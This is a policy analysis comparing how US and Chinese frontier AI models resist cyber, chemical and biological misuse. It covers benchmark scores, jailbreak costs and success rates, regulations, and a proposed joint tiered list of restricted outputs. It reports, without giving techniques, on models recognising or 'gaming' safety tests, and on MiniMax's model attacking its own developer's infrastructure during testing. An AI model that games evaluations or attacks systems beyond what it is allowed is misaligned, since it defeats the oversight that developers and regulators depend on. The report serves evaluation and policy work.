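GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop exploits, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. At that point, an attacker who switched from the best American model to the best Chinese open-weight one would have met fewer refusals but received much less capable help.

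### Kimi K3 and the narrowing gap in cyber ability

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based mainly on two tests. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each built on a real flaw in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network. Breaking into it completely takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

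| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in the most severe kind of exploit | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models in earlier testing had managed six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there corresponds to attacking a small, poorly protected business.

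Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. However, UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. The test compares what the models can do, and ordinary customers of the American companies would have faced filters that the testers did not.

This picture lasted less than five months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated December 8, reports that the Chinese model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Neither model finished the hardest one. UK AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyberattacks by four to seven months, and it thinks that lag has broadly held. Both groups have improved,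 so attackers can now download a model about as capable as the best closed models were in June.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of UK AISI's cyber tasks, and the testers did not need a jailbreak. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Yet *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model answered only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but up to 99.4% when testers tried to bypass its safeguards. The refusal rates for direct requests probably differ between the two tests because the requests were worded differently. A model can learn to refuse requests that state a criminal purpose and still do the same work when no such purpose is mentioned.

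### Tests by Chinese bodies

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, runs what it calls China's first third-party platform for monitoring frontier AI risks. Its first report, summarized in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, covered models from 15 leading developers in the US and China as of the third quarter of 2025. Concordia scored each model on capability and safety, then identified those for which no other model was both more capable and less safe. Most of these were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

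The platform's ranking largely agrees with CAISI's. On a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Their overall risk index also stayed low in every domain, whereas DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models had early peaks in cyber, biological and chemical risk that later came down. Because the platform is run by a Chinese organization, which has no obvious reason to favor American companies, its results are better evidence of an American lead in safeguards than Lutnick's announcement.

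Concordia did not find safeguards adequate in general. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, but on another set only 15% did. The models were presumably no more dangerous in the second test, whose questions were either harder to recognize as harmful or based on a different standard of harm. A pass mark of 80% would therefore have produced very different lists of approved models depending on the question set.

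Titles in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, and in August that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Both can be true if the models' capabilities grow faster than their safeguards improve.

*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), released in late November, is Concordia AI's most detailed published work on one Chinese model. It examines an update of V4 Pro alongside its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but the fee did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

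The new version was considerably safer than its predecessor, and its dangerous abilities remained below those of the best open-weight and closed models. It could help someone find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses still reduced its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, such as those on a hosted service, improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia gave a paying customer a fairly unflattering report, which suggests that its evaluation was independent.

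The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, tests what models are able to do. For each risk, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for what it considers intolerable. In its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), none of the recent frontier models it evaluated crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks either, though the Kimi results suggest that this finding is out of date. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had already crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. In its updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), it calls AI safety "a global public good" and urges collective action.

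### American models that score badly

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four American models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks them by how much it would cost an attacker to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding one that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and finding one for cyber alone cost $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

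These amounts assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. Even so, an attacker refused by Claude could have turned to another American model for the price of a restaurant meal, so displacement does not require a Chinese model.

Newer American models also differ, though by less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the American security startup Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, it was 2.9% for biological weapons requests to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In Gray Swan's public competition that month, the easiest of 24 models to break was an American one, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Attempts against it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the hardest model.

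Even the best-protected models have weaknesses. UK AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had examined by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although one model took experts 40 times as much effort to break as another. In the spring of 2026, auditors from the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model took under 12 hours to produce attack plans that the office judged feasible, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The plans involved explosives and physical attacks on the power grid, so they fall outside guidelines on cyber, chemical and biological misuse.

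Company practices show a similar spread. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades how companies manage risk rather than how their models respond, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Whoever picks the questions has a lot of influence over the result, as DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates for V4 Pro show. Outside testing matters more because Chinese developers publish so few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021 and found safety results for 31, nine of which had them by launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which reports the count, adds that companies may have tested in private. SemiAnalysis did not do the same count for American companies.

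CAISI also ran the models differently when it compared GLM-5.2 with American models. It used the American models through hosted services with the developers' filters on, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without added filters. This is the right comparison for an attacker who can download and run the Chinese models the same way. It is unfair to the Chinese side as a comparison of the companies' hosted services, possibly by a wide margin, given how much external guardrails improved DeepSeek's scores in Concordia's test.

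A model's behavior can also depend on the language of the prompt. CAISI (2025) asked an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, about politically sensitive subjects in four languages. Its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. This was a test of censorship, and requests about weapons may not show the same pattern. But a developer who trains refusals mainly in one language could easily leave gaps in another, which an English-only test would miss.

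#### Models that recognize a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, put models into invented scenarios that threatened their goals or their continued operation, and measured how often they recognized the setup. The rates, as given in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, were:

| Model | Developer | Recognized the test |
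|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning, so a low rate is not a sign of honesty. The rate may also rise. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models' rates had risen from almost zero to near the American level within a few months.

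Neo Research was testing whether models would misbehave on their own initiative, so the consequences for misuse tests are uncertain. A model that treats a task as a possible test might refuse more than usual and appear safer than it is. It might also help more than usual, on the assumption that nobody will get hurt, in which case a test on a simulated network would make it appear more dangerous than it is. Evaluators can't use the recognition rate to correct a score without knowing whether recognition raised or lowered it.

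*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of that year's report, lists the problem of models recognizing tests among its critical findings. To address this, Concordia checks its test logs for signs of such recognition. It found many in the new DeepSeek version, though again in tests of the model's own conduct, and advised caution in interpreting those results.

### What a common test would need

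Scientists from both countries already agree on the general principle. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, both sat on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose principles for AI systems include "validated deployment" and "adversarial resilience". Turning these principles into a test that both governments would accept requires agreement on four more points, starting with the categories of request.

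The hard categories are those in which the same answer would help both a researcher and an attacker. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a chemistry test for such cases. The American company Scale AI made the test with CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and US government experts helped decide the types of question. A joint test would need Chinese experts in the same role. It should also include legitimate questions, or a model that refused every chemistry question would get a perfect score.

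The individual questions have to stay secret. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they do not end up in training data, where a model could learn to refuse those particular questions without becoming any safer. The two governments could publish the categories with a few harmless examples. Each would then write its own questions and run them on both countries' models. Neither would have to share its questions, though even the results might reveal something about what each side knows.

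The scoring rules would have to fix the number of attempts, the languages, how much effort testers can put into jailbreaks, and whether they use the hosted or the downloaded version. The number of attempts alone can change the verdict. With one attempt, the biological scores were 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. With ten attempts, they would rise to about 25% and 47% if the attempts were independent.

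The number of questions also limits how low a failure rate a test can establish. Suppose a model refuses all 30 questions in a test the size of CAISI's cyber set. If the questions are a fair sample of their category, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, the model would have to refuse all the questions in a test of about 300.

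The pass mark could rise with a model's ability, so that a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would face a stricter limit than one that can barely write an exploit. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard that requires models to resist attacks that at least some developers already defend against, so a company could not argue that the standard is technically impossible to meet.

Any serious pass mark would be awkward for both governments. If in July they had required a universal jailbreak to cost at least $1,000 on FAR.AI's scale, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed. The US government would have had to tell two of the country's largest AI companies to improve their safeguards to meet a standard it had agreed with China.

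## Rules each country already applies to dangerous outputs

Neither the United States nor China has a law listing the chemical, biological or cyber requests that an AI model must refuse. China makes companies test their chatbots before launch, but mostly for political and other illegal content. The US government tests models for dangerous abilities, but only when companies volunteer. Three American states can fine developers, mainly for failing to publish and follow safety plans they write themselves.

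### China's binding rules

In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China and forbid content that incites subversion, endangers national security, promotes terrorism or extremism, or spreads violence, pornography or harmful falsehoods. Before launching a service that could sway public opinion, which in practice means almost any chatbot, a company must assess the service's security and file it with the CAC. The filing works much like a license, since officials test the model themselves and can delay the launch.

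The measures do not mention chemical weapons, biological weapons or hacking. Officials could probably treat a nerve agent recipe as a danger to national security, but a developer reading the measures would not learn which chemical or biological outputs are prohibited.

Companies use a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, to prepare for the filing. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would struggle to complete the filing. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. No item specifically covers weapons or cyberattacks, and the closest are terrorism, violence and a catch-all for other content that the law prohibits.

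Under the 2024 technical document that preceded the standard, a company keeps at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. The company also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, could extend this system to weapons fairly easily by adding them to the risks that the questions must cover.

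Chinese regulators had priorities other than dangerous outputs in 2026. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January with a general article on AI, which calls for better risk monitoring but sets no limits on outputs. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement to rules for labeling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. For example, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC punished the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI over their labels. In July, Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and false answers as the concerns behind it.

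Victims of misuse could also sue. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court makes the provider of a generative AI service liable only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A recognized list of forbidden outputs would make fault easier to prove, because a court could ask whether the provider had tried to block them.

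### Weapons in China's voluntary guidance

Chinese officials have addressed their concerns about weapons in guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covered automated cyberattacks and warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The committee recommended keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, limiting services to their intended purpose, and tracing how customers use AI systems so that nobody uses them to make weapons of mass destruction.

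Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, describes the danger in more detail. Models learn from broad datasets that may include basic weapons knowledge, and some can look up documents while answering. Without effective controls, extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" such weapons (framework quoted in China Daily). Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework, like version 1.0, is not binding. They add that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and that this is unlikely to change.

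Version 2.0 changes the description of the danger more than the countermeasure. The countermeasure Sheehan and Singer quote from it, excluding sensitive weapons data from training, repeats the 2024 text almost word for word. Excluding this data would not stop a model from looking up the same material in a document while answering, which is one of the two routes version 2.0 describes.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its preface says that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent, and is reshaping the balance between attack and defense. A new appendix covers the risks of AI agents. The framework's principles still put innovation first.

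Guidance from TC260 can become binding quickly. Four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan for the technical standards to carry it out. Some of the labeling standards took effect within another nine months, and by 2026 the CAC was punishing apps for breaking labeling rules. Guidance on weapons could become binding in the same way, although labeling also served the government's existing interest in controlling content.

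The closest Chinese counterpart to an American company's safety plan is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published in July 2025. It covers cyber, biological and chemical misuse, and sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can deploy green-zone models as usual, should add safeguards to yellow-zone models and restrict their deployment, and should suspend development or deployment of red-zone models. Evaluators choose a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do. The framework is voluntary, though the laboratory uses it in its own tests.

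### Federal arrangements in the United States

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity that told federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The developer of such a model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, as A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains. The order set an August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework behind this process. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model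 Framework* (2026) calls the order "light-touch".

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. In September, advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to release it. The secrecy also matters for talks with China, because China cannot match the threshold without seeing it. A model that was weak at hacking but unusually good at biology could fall below the threshold.

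CAISI also tests models before release under agreements with individual developers. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study that covers events through June. These agreements cover national security risks in general, not only cyber.

The government can also compel AI companies to act. On June 12 it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Center for American Progress calls this unprecedented and says it forced the models' removal from public access. The action restricted who could use the models but set no standard for what the models must refuse.

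The broadest federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, including for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. An internal team would check that these controls work, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent board committee would oversee the process. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

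In early December the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place and aim to hold a first compliance meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the January standards are internal, each of the six companies could also set a different minimum.

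### State laws and the attempts to override them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This includes harm from a model "providing expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The definition excludes information already available in similar form elsewhere, so it focuses on the help a model adds.

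The cyber clause in *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) is much narrower, covering a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It would therefore not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step through a ransomware attack, even though this is exactly the kind of user joint guidelines would aim to stop.

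California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a basic report on each such model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers dangerous abilities, safeguards and outside testing. The law does not tell developers what their models must refuse. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

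Under California's rules, a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions but harms nobody does not by itself count as a critical safety incident. A developer might therefore not report it to the state, although this is the kind of failure that a joint baseline would most need to detect early.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but generally requires incident reports within 72 hours. Its fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois passed a comparable law in mid-2026, as KPMG (2026) reports. It is the only one of the three that requires an outside evaluation. Drafts of the California and New York laws included this requirement, but legislators removed it.

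So far, no federal effort has overridden any of the three laws. In 2025 Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding, but an order cannot repeal a state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a House proposal from June. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the sponsors had not formally introduced it as of early December, and that new California bills include independent oversight of frontier developers.

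The federal drafts would add rules as well as remove them. The House draft would require assessments by an independent third party, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. A Senate draft from September would give companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). For now, the GW center expects many developers to follow the strictest common state standard wherever they operate. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

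### Are company promises converging?

The largest American developers wrote safety frameworks before any state required them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each list dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describe how the company tests new models for them and when it adds safeguards. Separate usage policies forbid customers from developing weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, which gives the companies grounds to close accounts.

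SB 53 makes these promises partly enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. The developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) argues that the two groups are making similar promises. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, an initiative of an industry alliance that China's industry ministry guides. Both these commitments and the ones that mostly Western companies signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 include red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find weaknesses), openness about what models can do, and staff responsible for safety, and some of the wording is identical.

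Singer also found that the Chinese commitments, unlike the Seoul ones, do not center on red lines. The Seoul signatories promised to define risks that their models must not pose and to say what they would do if a model crossed that line. The Chinese commitments cover data security and open-source projects more fully. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive to a government relying on AI for economic growth. For joint guidelines, red lines are the most important part to have in common, because a capability threshold is one.

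The companies have done less than they promised. Chinese companies rarely publish safety results, as SemiAnalysis's count showed, and American companies have also fallen short. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven leading firms worldwide reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. In a separate tracker of the Seoul commitments, Anthropic received a B– and other leading developers a C or worse.

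The best evidence of convergence comes from two recent decisions by Chinese developers. In late 2026, almost two years after signing the commitments, DeepSeek published a systemic risk policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax withheld some abilities from the public version of its M4 model. MiniMax said that M4 had found serious, previously unknown software flaws and attacked the company's own infrastructure during testing. The company plans to offer the withheld abilities only to selected research institutions in China.

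This resembles Anthropic's decision in April to restrict its Mythos model, and it is more persuasive than a signature because withholding abilities can lose a company customers. Ma's article relies largely on the companies' own accounts, and it appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible. Other developers have not followed. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro despite the model's weak safeguards against cyber misuse. The companies' promises are becoming more alike on procedures and, in a few companies, on conditions for release, but much less so on what companies disclose or how their models behave.

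### The rules compared

| Rule | Domains | Who is bound | Trigger | Required safeguard | Outside testing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI measures and national standard | None by name | Providers of public services in China | Public launch | Screen training data, refuse prohibited content | Officials, before launch | Warnings, suspension, fines under other laws |
| China: TC260 frameworks | Cyber, chemical, biological | Nobody | None | Recommended only: exclude weapons data, trace end use | Recommended only | None |
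| China: AI Safety Commitments | Severe threats in general | 17 companies, by promise | Work on advanced models | Red-teaming, disclosure, safety staff | No fixed requirement | None |
| US: June executive order | Cyber | Developers who volunteer | Score on a classified benchmark | None | Government access for up to 30 days | None |
| US: CAISI agreements | National security risks | Five developers, by agreement | Planned release | None | CAISI | None |
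| US: White House Accord | Cyber, chemical, biological | Six companies, by promise | Training or deploying a frontier model | Monitoring, internal team, board oversight | External auditor | None |
| US: state laws | Chemical, biological; cyber if the model acts with little human control | Frontier developers, mainly the largest | Over 10²⁶ training operations in California and New York | Publish and follow a safety framework | Required only in Illinois | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California |
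| Both: company frameworks | Vary | The company itself | The company's own thresholds | The company's choice | The company's choice | None, except under state law |

The two governments could adopt several items from this table without new legislation. Both could state that frontier models must not help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, since the Accord and the TC260 frameworks already name all three dangers. They could also ask developers to test for these dangers before release, to put a team in charge of testing and to publish a summary of the results. Together, the Accord and the Chinese commitments cover most of these steps.

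Each government also has a way to put the items into practice. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and TC260 can revise its guidance and the list behind the refusal test. California's SB 53 would also help, because it requires large developers to explain how they approach incorporating international standards into their frameworks. If a joint US-China text counted as such a standard, those developers would have to address it publicly, though they would not have to adopt it.

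The rules have separate triggers: China's apply when a company launches a public service, California's apply when training passes a certain amount of computing, and the federal order applies when a model scores highly enough on a secret test. A Chinese developer that built a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and offered it only abroad could avoid both California's threshold and China's filing requirement. A shared baseline would work better with a threshold based on measured ability, which both governments could test.

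Only China has a general system for stopping a chatbot from launching. The United States would probably need a law, such as the Senate draft, to introduce one. Only the United States has outside auditors for company controls, fines for breaking a published safety plan, and legal protection for employees who report dangers. That employee protection exists in California but not in New York. China could create its own versions of these measures, though nothing in its 2026 enforcement suggests that it plans to.

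The only American penalties in the table come from state laws that the federal government wants to override. If Congress overrode them without creating federal penalties, American negotiators would be asking China to enforce restrictions that American companies could ignore without being fined.

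## A common list of chemical and biological outputs

Help from AI models with chemical and biological weapons is the most likely subject for a first joint list. Both countries have renounced these weapons by treaty, and neither would gain if a terrorist group acquired one. An engineered disease released anywhere could spread to both countries.

Specialists in both countries have proposed cooperation on this kind of misuse. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and biological misuse a logical starting point. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander urged the US administration to seek common ground with China on stopping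 AI models from helping "bad actors" acquire chemical and biological weapons. They suggest that the two countries exchange red-teaming methods, much as the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify arms control. Neither article specifies what a model should refuse.

### What both countries have already promised

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans members from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and from helping anyone else do so. Members must also make these acts crimes under their own laws. The United States and China have both been members since the convention took effect in 1997.

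The convention sorts the chemicals it names into three schedules, according to how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 holds toxic chemicals and weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that factories produce in bulk but that could also be used as weapons or to make them. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

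The ban covers any toxic chemical, whether or not it is on the schedules, unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or research, and the type and amount suit that purpose. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, after attackers had used one in Salisbury, England, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends only on purpose, with no schedules of specific agents, and the convention has no inspectors. The United States ratified it in 1975 and China joined in 1984.

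United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, comes closest to the subject of joint AI guidelines because it concerns non-state actors. It requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by such actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as well as any help with those attempts. The United States and China both voted for it. The resolution sets no duties for AI developers, but the two governments could present a joint list as a way of carrying it out, without having to negotiate a new principle.

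Chinese and American institutions have also written voluntary guidance together. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, wrote the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines (2021), which set out ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. Under one principle, scientists should weigh possible harm before they publish. Experts from both countries agreed on this text when relations were poor, though general principles are easier to agree on than a list of forbidden outputs.

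The screening of DNA orders is a closer working example. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialized companies, and someone trying to build a dangerous virus might do the same. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium is an industry group whose American and Chinese members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A buyer refused by one member should therefore be refused by another. The buyer could still go to a company outside the group, so screening has the same displacement problem as AI safeguards.

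Export controls would be a more awkward basis for a list. The Australia Group, an informal body of more than 40 governments, keeps common lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment whose export needs a license. China, unlike the United States, is not a member. It controls many of the same items under its own laws but has long complained that such groups restrict peaceful trade. For chemistry, negotiators could use the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both countries accept. For biology, they could compare the American list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most tightly, with the Chinese catalogue that ranks pathogens by danger.

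### From a treaty's purposes to a model's outputs

The treaties define a weapon largely by what someone intends to do with a substance. A model has only the user's request to go on, and the user can lie. A list for AI models therefore has to define restricted outputs by their content and specify in advance which content is too dangerous to provide, whatever reason the user gives.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, show one way of doing this. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organization, had 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 test questions in three sets. One set covers ordinary biology, which models should always answer. Another covers sensitive research, which models should discuss only with verified scientists. The last covers a narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. The researchers propose that frontier developers adopt the scheme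 as a minimum baseline, without waiting for one another. A joint list could extend it to chemistry:

| Tier | What it covers | Unverified users | Verified users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Textbook science, history, policy, medical and safety advice | Answer | Answer |
| Sensitive | Detailed help with professional work that someone could misuse | General explanation only | Answer |
| Prohibited | Direct help to make, enhance or spread a weapon, or to evade the controls on its ingredients | Refuse | Refuse |

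Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describe versions of the middle tier that developers already run. The prohibited tier would need one exception, because somebody has to test whether a model still has the dangerous knowledge. Marshall and colleagues would allow specially vetted biosecurity experts to run these tests.

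The chemical schedules would help developers decide which substances to look at, but the tiers classify answers rather than substances. Sarin is in Schedule 1, yet its history belongs in the open tier, while advice on turning a Schedule 3 chemical into a weapon belongs in the prohibited tier even though factories handle that chemical every day. A filter that blocked the names of scheduled chemicals would refuse a plastics worker asking about protective equipment and miss a dangerous question that named no chemical. To catch models that rely on this kind of name matching, BioTIER includes prompts that don't name any organism.

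The refusals that current models have in common provide only a small starting point for the list. Of the 398 BioTIER questions in the two restricted sets, only ten were consistently refused by all 52 American, Chinese and European models tested.

A vaccine researcher could ask questions from all three tiers in one afternoon. The researcher first asks why some vaccines contain a live, weakened virus while others contain only a piece of one. This is textbook science, so the model answers it for anyone.

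Next, the researcher describes a vaccine strain that is growing poorly and asks for help finding out why. The work is legitimate, but producers of live vaccines have to grow the virus they want to prevent, and much of the same advice would help someone growing it for another reason. The model gives unverified users a general explanation of what can go wrong, and works through the details with users whose institution has verified who they are.

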